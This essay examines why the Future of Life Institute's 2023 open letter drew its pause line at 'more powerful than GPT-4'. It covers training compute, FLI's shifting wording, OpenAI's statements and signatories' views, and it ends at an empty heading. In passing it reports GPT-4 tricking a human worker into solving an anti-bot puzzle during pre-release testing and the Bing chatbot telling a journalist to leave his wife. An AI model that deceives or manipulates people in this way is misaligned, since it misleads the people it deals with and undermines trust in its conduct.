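# Why "more powerful than GPT-4" became the line for the 2023 AI training pause

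## The letter, GPT-4 and the terms of the debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI lab to immediately halt "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and had gone on sale about a week before the letter's date. Roughly 30,000 people signed, but no general pause followed. The GPT-4 line is hard to define precisely, and explaining why takes some background on how developers build these models.

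### What FLI asked for

FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system built under them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

FLI asked for a pause of at least six months and set no explicit condition for lifting it, but it also wrote that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken strictly, that standard could keep the pause in place for years. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner and the letter's best-known scientific backer, told a press conference that six months was "not going to be enough" to find all the solutions but that "we have to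 start somewhere", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an account from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

FLI listed dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". Loss of control, in this debate, means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. FLI blamed a race among labs to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

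The proposed pause would not have covered most AI work. In the letter, FLI called for a step back from the race to ever-larger models, not a pause on AI development in general, and wanted researchers to use the time to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. Two days after the letter became public, FLI added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect systems already on the market and concerned "a very small pool of actors". So a firm could have kept selling a customer-service bot that ran on GPT-4, and a university group could have kept training a small model.

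FLI also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing hardware, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research, none of which depended on a line. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, summarized the case as the message that societies "need time to adapt". On that account, the pause was mainly meant to allow time for these other measures.

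FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook) and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. FLI says everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. Signatures therefore show that people found the GPT-4 line acceptable, but give little evidence of who chose it or why.

Counts of the letter's signatures differ. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later Akhil gave "over 30,000". The copy of the letter that FLI saved on 5 May shows 27,565, and by 2026 the letter's page on FLI's website showed 31,810. The count probably fell between March and May because FLI checked the signatures. The letter had leaked onto social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters had added people who never signed, so the early total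 may well have included names that FLI later removed. The prominent names are more certain, and they include three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, which was one of the few organisations a pause would have bound.

### From ChatGPT to the letter

The events leading up to the letter took four months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). Murray (2023), writing about the letter for the University of California, recalls that more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January, and that a Microsoft chatbot made headlines in February by telling a journalist to leave his wife.

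OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Willison (2023) reproduces the opening of the announcement, in which OpenAI called the model the latest milestone in its effort at "scaling up deep learning" and so presented it as a product of scale. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. It also acknowledged that the difference between the two could be subtle in casual conversation.

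FLI dated its letter 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, but held it under embargo while it gathered signatures. The letter became public on 29 March, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little, described it in TIME as "published today". The drafters had therefore learned what they knew about GPT-4 when they settled the wording either in the first days after its release or from people with early access.

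### How developers make a language model

GPT-4 is at bottom a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. To answer a question it predicts the first word of a plausible reply, adds that word to the text, predicts the next, and so on. (GPT-4 also accepts images, but it replies in text.)

The program consists mostly of parameters, numbers that set how strongly each small unit in a large network influences the others. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The developer sets these numbers through training rather than by hand. The model is given a passage and predicts the next word, and the developer's software compares the prediction with the actual word and shifts every parameter very slightly to improve the prediction. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. The whole computation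 is called a training run, and it produces the finished set of parameters that the developer runs as a product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of a run for a leading model now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Large runs use about 10^25 FLOP or more. A chip that sustained a million billion operations per second would need over 300 years to do that many, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, stands for operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

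Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text a model is trained on, so a smaller model trained on a lot of text can take more compute than a larger one trained on little. A rule about "larger" models could therefore cover different models than a rule about compute, and FLI itself used both "larger" and "more powerful".

### New models and reworked ones

Developers train models in stages, and what a pause on "training" would stop depends heavily on which stages it covers. The process just described is pre-training, which uses most of the compute. It produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but hasn't been trained to be helpful, and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training, or fine-tuning, comes next and shapes how the model behaves. It takes far less compute and much more human labour.

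ChatGPT shows how far the second stage can go. OpenAI (2022) said at its launch that it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Other trainers ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers, then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. So the product that set off that winter's public excitement did not come from a new giant training run. If a "nothing more powerful than GPT-3.5" pause had been in force in the autumn of 2022, ChatGPT would on most readings have gone ahead.

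Fine-tuning seems to add very little to a model's exam performance. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and fine-tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions, and the company concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training. On a test of resisting common falsehoods, however, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the fine-tuned model was much better. Developers can also expand what people can do with a model, without another pre-training run, by adding software called scaffolding that lets it search the web, keep notes or operate a computer.

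FLI's reference to a race to "ever-larger" models suggests it had new pre-training runs in mind. But the letter's central sentence covers training in general, and OpenAI was promising at the time to keep "updating and improving GPT-4 at a regular cadence". The letter leaves open whether a sufficiently improved GPT-4 would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

### Why a larger run meant a more capable model

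Capability means what a model can do, as distinct from its size or the compute used to train it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is nowhere near one now.

Developers expected the next larger training run to yield a more capable model because previous ones had. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs. As developers added compute, models' prediction errors shrank so regularly that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, using formulas called scaling laws. Smaller errors had generally come with better results on exams, coding and reading, but it was much harder to predict which new abilities a larger run would bring.

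A model trained with more compute is not always more capable, because a developer with better methods gets more out of the same number of operations. Bengio and colleagues give a later example from OpenAI, whose GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although it probably took less compute to train. Compute was nonetheless a reasonable rough guide to a model's power in 2023.

### A line named after a product

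FLI defined the line for the pause by naming a product, GPT-4. Regulators who want to stop something dangerous usually name an amount or a harm. FLI could have done the same by naming a number of FLOP or a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

The line therefore depended on the phrase "more powerful", which is hard to apply even to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models that everybody could compare. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on nearly everything OpenAI tried, but on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 30 points out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. One such result hardly makes GPT-3.5 the stronger model, but it does mean that a lab whose new system beat GPT-4 at some things and trailed it at others would have had no agreed way to tell whether that system was more powerful.

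The pause was to apply to training, but a lab can measure a model's capability only once the model exists. To comply, a developer would have had to judge before starting a training run whether the resulting model would be more powerful than GPT-4. In practice, that means relying on something known in advance, and compute is the obvious candidate.

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute or parameter count. In its technical report, the company said it was withholding both, along with the hardware and training method, because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Its main rivals, Google and Anthropic, could calculate the compute for their own planned training runs but had no official GPT-4 figure to compare it with. An outside inspector would have had the same problem, even though the pause was supposed to be verifiable.

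FLI almost certainly knew about the problem. Its letter cites the same technical report as evidence that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and Akhil remarked in the newsletter of 31 March that OpenAI had departed from the norm by giving no details about GPT-4. Naming GPT-4 did have one advantage over specifying a number of FLOP, because in March 2023 almost everyone who might sign the letter or read about it in a newspaper had heard of GPT-4.

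## How the letter's authors worded and explained the line

Almost as soon as the letter came out, people asked FLI what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Two days later, FLI included the complaint in its own FAQ ("we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means") and answered it. By mid-April it had described the line in four ways. The descriptions mean much the same thing in conversation, but a lab deciding whether it could start a particular training run would have reached different answers depending on which one it used.

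### Four descriptions of one line

The Future of Life Institute's letter calls for a pause on training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Taken at face value, this means testing a finished model against GPT-4 to see which can do more, regardless of size.

Later in the letter, FLI called for labs to step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". A black box is a system whose inner workings people cannot follow, and emergent capabilities are ones that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The phrase describes what FLI disliked about the industry's direction, but it seems unworkable as a test. A lab knows a model's size before training it but can't know which capabilities will emerge, and GPT-4 and many weaker models were already black boxes.

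On 31 March the Future of Life Institute opened its FAQ by saying that it wanted a pause on training models "larger than GPT-4". It justified the switch from "more powerful" to "larger" by claiming that most researchers regard total training compute as a good proxy for power. It added that the pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but didn't name one. "Could, for example" reads like a suggestion for making the line workable, not a report of what the drafters had already decided.

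The last version is in *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute's brief for governments dated 12 April 2023. It says FLI had called for a pause on "the riskiest and most resource-intensive AI experiments", meaning those that seek to "further scale up the size and general capabilities" of "the most powerful systems ...". This is the most careful of the four versions. The "and" means a run would have to aim at both size and capability, and "general" leaves out large models built for one narrow job. The word "seek" makes the developer's intention count, which solves the problem that nobody can measure a model before it exists. The phrase "the most powerful systems developed to date" replaces GPT-4. Read literally, that boundary moves whenever somebody builds a stronger model, so one lab that broke the pause would have raised the limit for all the others.

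Four imaginary projects bring out the differences. "Larger" here means more training compute.

| Project | Inside the pause if the line is "more powerful than GPT-4"? | "Larger than GPT-4"? | Scaling up "size and general capabilities"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run with three times GPT-4's compute and poor methods, which produces a weaker model | No, though the lab finds out only at the end | Yes | Yes, because the lab was trying for both |
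| A run with half GPT-4's compute and better methods, which produces a stronger model | Yes | No | Probably not |
| More fine-tuning and new tools for GPT-4 itself | Yes, if the result counts as more powerful | No | No |
| A very large run for a model that only forecasts the weather | Unclear | Yes | No |

The small run with better methods is the awkward case for FLI, because developers' methods keep improving. FLI acknowledged in the brief that better algorithms would reduce the resources that training needs. Over six months the gap between size and power would probably have stayed small, so "larger" would have been a decent stand-in for "more powerful", but it would not have been one over the years that a strict reading of the letter allows.

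The signatories agreed only to the letter's wording, "more powerful", and the versions based on size are FLI's own. FLI stated at the top of the FAQ that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, and the policy brief came out weeks after most of them had signed. The most likely reason FLI moved so freely between power and size is that the largest language models in March 2023 were also the strongest, and the drafters used the two terms as synonyms.

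### The clause about GPT-5

An early draft of the letter named GPT-5 as one of the systems to be paused. Wired's first story on the letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), quoted the call to pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 with the words "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the magazine that the company was not training GPT-5. Late on 29 March, Wired added a note saying that the story now reflected the final letter and that an earlier draft had contained an error.

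This draft is the public's only glimpse of how the letter was written. It set the same boundary as the final letter, and the clause only gave an example of what lay beyond it. But the example suggests that at some stage the drafters thought OpenAI was already training its next model. If they did, drawing the line just above GPT-4 would have needed little debate, since it would stop that training run. The clause doesn't show what other wordings they considered, or whether they considered any.

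Once the clause was gone, the letter named no training run that the pause would interrupt, and OpenAI could have agreed to the pause without changing its immediate plans. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 13 April that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and said "we are not and won't for some time". He also said that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023).

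Altman's complaint about nuance had some substance. He said that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues", which FLI had left out entirely. In March OpenAI had announced plugins, add-ons that let GPT-4 fetch new information, run the code it wrote and take actions for a user. Plugins don't need a larger training run, so a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have affected them. It is unclear whether the letter's phrase, "more powerful than GPT-4", covered plugins or any other improved version of GPT-4.

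The complaint was also convenient for Altman, because it moved attention from training runs that OpenAI might want to start later to work that nobody was proposing to stop. The Future of Life Institute had already discussed plugins in its policy brief, dated the day before Altman spoke, and said they widened the range of harm AI systems could do. It proposed to address them through legal liability for developers and the firms that use their models, separately from the pause.

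There is a second gap of the same kind, between training and release, because the letter covers only training. According to Wong, OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, so a lab might already have a finished, unreleased model that was stronger than anything on sale. It could have released that model during the pause without breaking the letter's terms. Stuart Russell, who signed the letter and was one of the experts FLI consulted, nonetheless described it to the World Economic Forum in 2023 as a call for a pause on the "development and release of still more powerful models", which is a wider rule than the letter's.

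### OpenAI's own words

FLI based its case for pausing at that moment partly on a statement by OpenAI. The letter quotes a sentence from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, a few weeks before it released GPT-4. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, there as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that "at some point" outside reviewers might need to look at future systems before training began, and that the leading developers might need to agree on slower growth in the compute they used. FLI replied in the letter, "We agree. That point is now."

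Quoting OpenAI was clever, since the company could hardly call its own idea absurd. OpenAI had not said when the point it described would come or how anyone would recognise it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* criticised this vagueness by comparing OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. By answering "That point is now", FLI was trying to make OpenAI explain why the time had not come.

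But FLI asked for more than OpenAI had contemplated. OpenAI wrote of limiting how fast compute grows, while FLI wanted growth beyond GPT-4 to stop for at least six months. If, for example, each new leading model used five times the compute of the one before, a limit on the rate might reduce that to two times. Under the FLI pause, the next model could use no more compute than the last one.

In the same paragraph as the quoted sentence, OpenAI favoured independent audits before release, public standards for when a developer should halt a training run, and giving major governments insight into runs "above a certain scale". FLI wanted all of these or something close to them. Like the GPT-4 line, the quoted sentence applies to training, before release, and to "future systems", which in practice means whatever follows the current one. FLI may have modelled its line on that sentence, but this is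 only an inference from the similarity.

Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI described an approach to safety that weighs against a pause. It planned to release gradually stronger systems so that people and institutions could get used to each one while the stakes were fairly low, which it thought was better than a sudden jump. It added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which implies a lab that stopped at GPT-4 would learn less about controlling later models. FLI in effect replied that researchers still had plenty of safety work to do on existing systems.

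The two sides disagreed more about when labs should slow down than about whether they ever should. OpenAI thought developers would probably need to coordinate to "slow down at critical junctures", and FLI thought March 2023 was one. Settling that would have required an account of what makes a juncture critical, and neither side had published one.

### The argument, step by step

FLI never set its reasoning out in order. Putting together the letter, the FAQ and the policy brief gives something like this:

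1. Existing systems already rival people at general tasks. FLI stated this in the letter, citing OpenAI's technical report and an early Microsoft study of GPT-4.
2. More training compute brings more capability. FLI stated this in the FAQ and the brief. In the letter it is only implicit, in phrases such as "ever-larger".
3. Nobody can tell in advance which abilities a larger model will have. FLI stated this in the letter, and repeated it in the brief, where it wrote of "unexpected (and often unknown) emergent capabilities".
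4. The safeguards are not ready. FLI stated this too. It wrote that the planning and management such a technology needs "is not happening", and in the brief that the levers of government are slow.
5. The next large run might therefore produce a system that people cannot handle. This step is inferred. FLI came close to it in the FAQ, where it wrote of AI systems that "we don't know their upper bound".
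6. So labs should stop at GPT-4. FLI stated the demand, but why the stopping point should be GPT-4 in particular is again inferred.

The argument depends most on step 5, and FLI offered no direct evidence for it. The FAQ lists some alarming cases. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could propose new biochemical weapons. GPT-4, in a test before its release, had tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep bots out. A man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot that FLI called a "GPT clone". All of these cases involved systems that already existed, so a pause on stronger models would not have prevented them. They are reasons to worry about AI in general, but they do little to show that the danger begins just past GPT-4.

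FLI instead put the burden of proof on developers. It demanded that confidence come before development and grow with "the magnitude of a system's potential effects". A developer therefore had to show that its next model wouldn't be dangerous, and in March 2023 no developer could. Readers who accept this principle will find the argument fairly strong, but those who want some estimate of the danger before halting an industry will find step 5 missing.

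But the principle also implied that GPT-4 should come off the market, because FLI wrote that the latest systems could not be understood or predicted even by their creators, and GPT-4 was the latest. FLI instead proposed that people, having built powerful systems, could now enjoy an "AI summer" and "reap the rewards". One possible explanation is that GPT-4 was at least familiar, with millions of people finding its faults every day. Another is that FLI thought a demand to withdraw a popular product would lose it signatures and fail. The documents are consistent with both explanations.

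The first four steps don't single out GPT-4 either. They were nearly as true of GPT-3.5, and they would still have held for a model with twice GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 was different because it was the newest and strongest model, and a pause has to start from the current state of the technology. On this reading, the line marks a date more than a level of danger, and a similar letter a year earlier would have named a different model.

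FLI explained the line in terms of compute only after critics had called the line vague. It may have had compute in mind all along, since the letter asks governments to track "large pools of computational capability", or it may have chosen compute afterward as the most practical answer to the critics.

### What Bengio, Russell and Tegmark feared

By their own account, the people behind the line cared about what GPT-4 could do, which suggests that the line did more than mark a date. Yoshua Bengio explained his signature in an April 2023 post on his website, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before, and that an unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries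 to tell whether it is a machine or a human. Bengio described the systems at issue as "those that currently pass the Turing test", and he said that AI had passed "a critical threshold" because machines could now pose as people.

Bengio's appeal to the Turing test is the closest any of the main figures came to naming an ability that made GPT-4 the right place for the line. It doesn't quite work as a definition. By his own account, AI had already passed the test, so a rule based on it would have covered GPT-4 and arguably ChatGPT as well. He also used both "more powerful than GPT-4" and "larger than GPT-4" in the same post. His argument makes better sense as a claim about timing: the technology had just become good enough to deceive voters on a large scale, and laws take years to write, so developers should not build anything stronger in the meantime.

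Bengio wrote that the letter does not claim that GPT-4 will become autonomous, and that such a claim would be "technically wrong". He thought the likely danger was what people could do with these tools and their descendants, either from malice or because they didn't understand the consequences. He mentioned political disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. He also thought someone might one day build autonomous systems that act against human values. He wanted people to study that risk, but gave it less weight because it was further off and harder to estimate.

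Russell's view of GPT-4 was similar. In the World Economic Forum interview, he said he was "not too concerned at the moment about GPT-4 going rogue", at least in the sense of causing consequences that people would struggle to manage. As he understood them, language models found it hard to plan far ahead. He thought misuse was much more feasible. Someone could have GPT-4 read everything a person had posted online and write an article to weaken that person's support for Ukraine, and could do this for a million people "before lunch". Even if it worked on only one in ten, they could extend it to 50 million in the afternoon.

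Russell worried more about what would come next. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals, such as winning an election or an argument, so he thought it reasonable to assume that the models pick up goals of their own in training. He told CNN (2023) that May that "we don't know if they reason" and that nobody knew what internal goals they might have. A system with unknown goals is mostly a nuisance if it has little ability to plan, but adding that ability would make it more dangerous. Russell said that many people were already trying to add it, for instance by coupling a model to another copy of itself or by letting it use the conversation as a short-term record of its plan.

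Neither of those methods requires a new training run. Someone could have tried both on GPT-4 throughout a six-month pause, just as OpenAI could have gone on adding plugins. The GPT-4 line therefore gave only partial protection against the development Russell described, and he seems to have regarded it as a stopgap. For the longer term, he wanted rules that applied to systems of any size. They would have banned AI systems from impersonating humans and penalised firms whose systems gave unlicensed medical or legal advice directly to the public. A developer that couldn't make its system comply would not be allowed to release it, even if the model was already popular or hard to control, so the rules, if enforced, would have covered GPT-4.

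Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI and was its president, emphasized GPT-4's successors even more strongly. In April 2023 he discussed the letter at length with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a transcript of part of the conversation, quotes him as saying that "it's not GPT-4 that's terrifying" and calling it "baby technology". He asked Fridman to imagine Neanderthals who use advanced biotechnology to breed *Homo sapiens*. A wise elder fears that the new species will outsmart them, but the others point to the first two babies, which are cute and obviously harmless. Tegmark compared GPT-4 to the babies and said that stronger systems from OpenAI and other companies would build on its ideas.

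The analogy explains why someone might find GPT-4 tolerable and still want to stop there. But Tegmark was assuming that language models would grow up as reliably as babies do, which nobody had shown. In partial support, he said that capabilities had advanced faster than many people expected, while policy and safety research had gone slower. He added that much of the technical safety work had been "banking on" the idea that poorly understood systems like language models could not reach AGI, and that developers would have to build something easier to understand first. GPT-4 had shaken his confidence in that. He summed up the case for a pause by saying, "That's why we need a little more time."

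Tegmark also told Fridman that the systems he feared were "going to look nothing like a large language model". He expected the danger to come once a model, or the people using it, found a way to make much better technology with it. He listed steps that safety researchers had long warned against, including connecting an AI to the internet and teaching it to write code, which he called the first step towards a system that improves itself. Developers had already taken both steps with models no stronger than GPT-4. If existing models that write software could lead to a dangerous system, a ban on larger training runs would not prevent that. Tegmark's fear therefore supports some kind of pause better than it supports drawing the line at GPT-4.

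Some people attached to FLI were more worried about GPT-4 itself. When Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also helped found FLI, gave an interview about the letter, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* listed among its topics how big a bullet "we dodged with the training of GPT-4". That wording implies that the training run was a risk that happened to turn out well. It would also explain why FLI wanted to stop labs before they trained a model, whereas most product regulation begins at the point of sale. By contrast, Peter Stone, a University of Texas computer scientist who signed the letter, told Wired that he was not personally worried about existential dangers. He thought people had barely had time to learn the uses and abuses of ChatGPT before GPT-4 replaced it, and he wanted some experience with the current model before anyone raced to build the next. For him, it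 was reason enough to draw the line at GPT-4 that it was the newest model.

The line had to suit both Tallinn and Stone, so it was bound to be loose. The main figures may not have minded much, since they hardly expected labs to obey it. Bengio wrote at the time that the hope of slowing the companies was "slim" but that starting a public discussion was worthwhile anyway. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. By then the pause had failed and it was easy to claim low expectations, but Bengio had said much the same while the outcome was still open.

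## How soon experts expected dangerous AI

The letter was worded loosely enough that people with very different expectations could sign it. One signatory might have thought the next model would probably be dangerous. Another might have thought it would probably be harmless, but that even a small chance of catastrophe was too much. A third might have expected no disaster for years but wanted to stop in 2023 because they thought stopping would get harder. Surveys, interviews and forecasts give some idea of who believed what.

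### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023, a chatbot in Microsoft's new, ChatGPT-powered version of its search engine, Bing, told a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft almost certainly did not intend this, so the exchange gave the public an example of a company releasing a model without predicting how it would behave.

The episode did little harm and is weak evidence that catastrophe was near, but it is better evidence of how companies behaved under pressure. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of people who signed the letter, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, launched the new Bing by announcing that "a race starts today", and that Google responded to the competition by setting up a fast-track review for AI releases. One signatory, the South African computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, called the industry's approach "pretty reckless" and complained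 that companies saw their prototypes "doing ridiculous things" and pressed on anyway. His complaint is mainly about releasing products too early, which a pause on training would not have fixed.

### What AI researchers expected

The best evidence of what researchers believed shortly before the letter is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,300 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2059.

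AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that such machines would one day exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly half (48%) gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, which AI Impacts published on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the letter's date, charts every individual answer. The survey got plenty of attention that year. AI Impacts' list of articles citing it includes one in The New York Times co-written by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the letter.

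The question behind the 48% concerned machines that outdo people at everything, and it had no date, so the figure should not be read as a warning about GPT-4's successor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2022 respondents gave such machines about a 10% chance of arriving by 2029. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 14%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 1.4% chance of catastrophe from such machines built by 2029, spread over several generations of models. This estimate is crude because it leaves out harm from weaker systems and assumes that an early arrival would be no worse than a late one. Even after a fairly large correction, the typical researcher would still be giving the next model only a small chance of causing disaster.

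AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, seven months after the letter, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The date for a 50% chance had moved to 2047, an unusual shift compared with earlier surveys.

| Year of survey | Date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
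| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

The 2022 date is a year later here than in the original report because AI Impacts has since cleaned the data again. Baobao Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions for the 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), so that row is only roughly comparable.

The expected date barely changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanations, but the letter and the publicity around it fell in the same period, and the surveys can't separate their effects. In March 2023 the latest survey pointed to about 2060, so the drafters could not have known about the shift.

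Researchers did not become more worried as the dates they predicted moved closer. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, while answers to questions that asked directly about extinction hardly changed. Researchers also disagreed about whether progress should slow down. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. Around 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. These results suggest that many researchers took the long-run danger seriously but did not think the field should slow down now.

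The dates are unreliable. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents' 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Estimates of risk may be even less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. Low response rates could also have skewed the sample, though Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups they checked had responded at similar rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the further concern that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to work in the field. The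 thirteen-year shift is more reliable than either date, because AI Impacts asked both groups the same question.

### Why early signatories signed

The surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom did not sign. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked signatories directly for a course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. The group included retired academics, law professors and chief executives as well as active AI researchers. Struckman and Kupiec describe the sample as very small and biased, since it consists of people who signed and then chose to reply.

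Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one, and he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Several had little attachment to the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. The signatories wanted attention from regulators and the public. Some also wanted to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped in a race. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

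A large majority did not share the letter's catastrophe scenario either. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told the students, adding that people had to deal with the "clear and present danger". He expected phishing emails to become better and more numerous. Rosman worried about criminals cloning a voice from a short recording to fake a kidnapping. Most of the interviewees brought up lost jobs. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, was angry about how companies treat the low-paid workers who moderate online content. None of these problems required a model more powerful than GPT-4, though such a model might have made some of them worse.

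James Koppel, a software researcher with a doctorate from MIT, was the clear exception. He thought that developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 was not safe at all, and argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths on average, as many as in a very large war, before counting the generations who would never be born. His argument applies even if the next model is unlikely to be dangerous.

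Koppel's argument works only if the 1% risk applies to the next model. If the risk comes from AI as a whole over several decades, GPT-4's successor might carry almost none of it, and a lab could reasonably build that model and stop later. A defender of Koppel could answer that nobody knows how the risk is distributed, so each new model might be the bad one. Rosman came close to this when he said that with AI there might be a future in which people "only have one shot" at getting something right. Koppel's argument also supports a much longer ban than FLI requested, since six months would not obviously bring the risk below 1%.

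The signatories as a group therefore probably didn't expect the next model to be catastrophic. Thirty-seven people can't represent some 30,000, but there is no obvious reason why the most frightened signatories would have been less likely to answer an email from two students. Struckman and Kupiec also asked signatories to rate statements from 1 to 5. One statement was that AGI was likely "within a lifetime", which someone could strongly agree with whether they expected it in 2026 or 2070. Separate statements covered whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but none covered what the next model would do.

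Whether people signed also didn't reliably show how worried they were. Murray spoke to three computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine. Pierre Baldi and Padhraic Smyth had signed. Baldi doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide pause but thought the letter useful for raising awareness, and Smyth was concerned that researchers lacked the tools to work out what trained models could do. Sameer Singh had declined to sign but also thought that the rapid adoption of poorly understood models could have "catastrophic consequences". He objected that FLI had emphasised the wrong danger. He feared models that seemed intelligent enough for critical uses but weren't reliable enough for them.

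### Tegmark's shrinking forecasts

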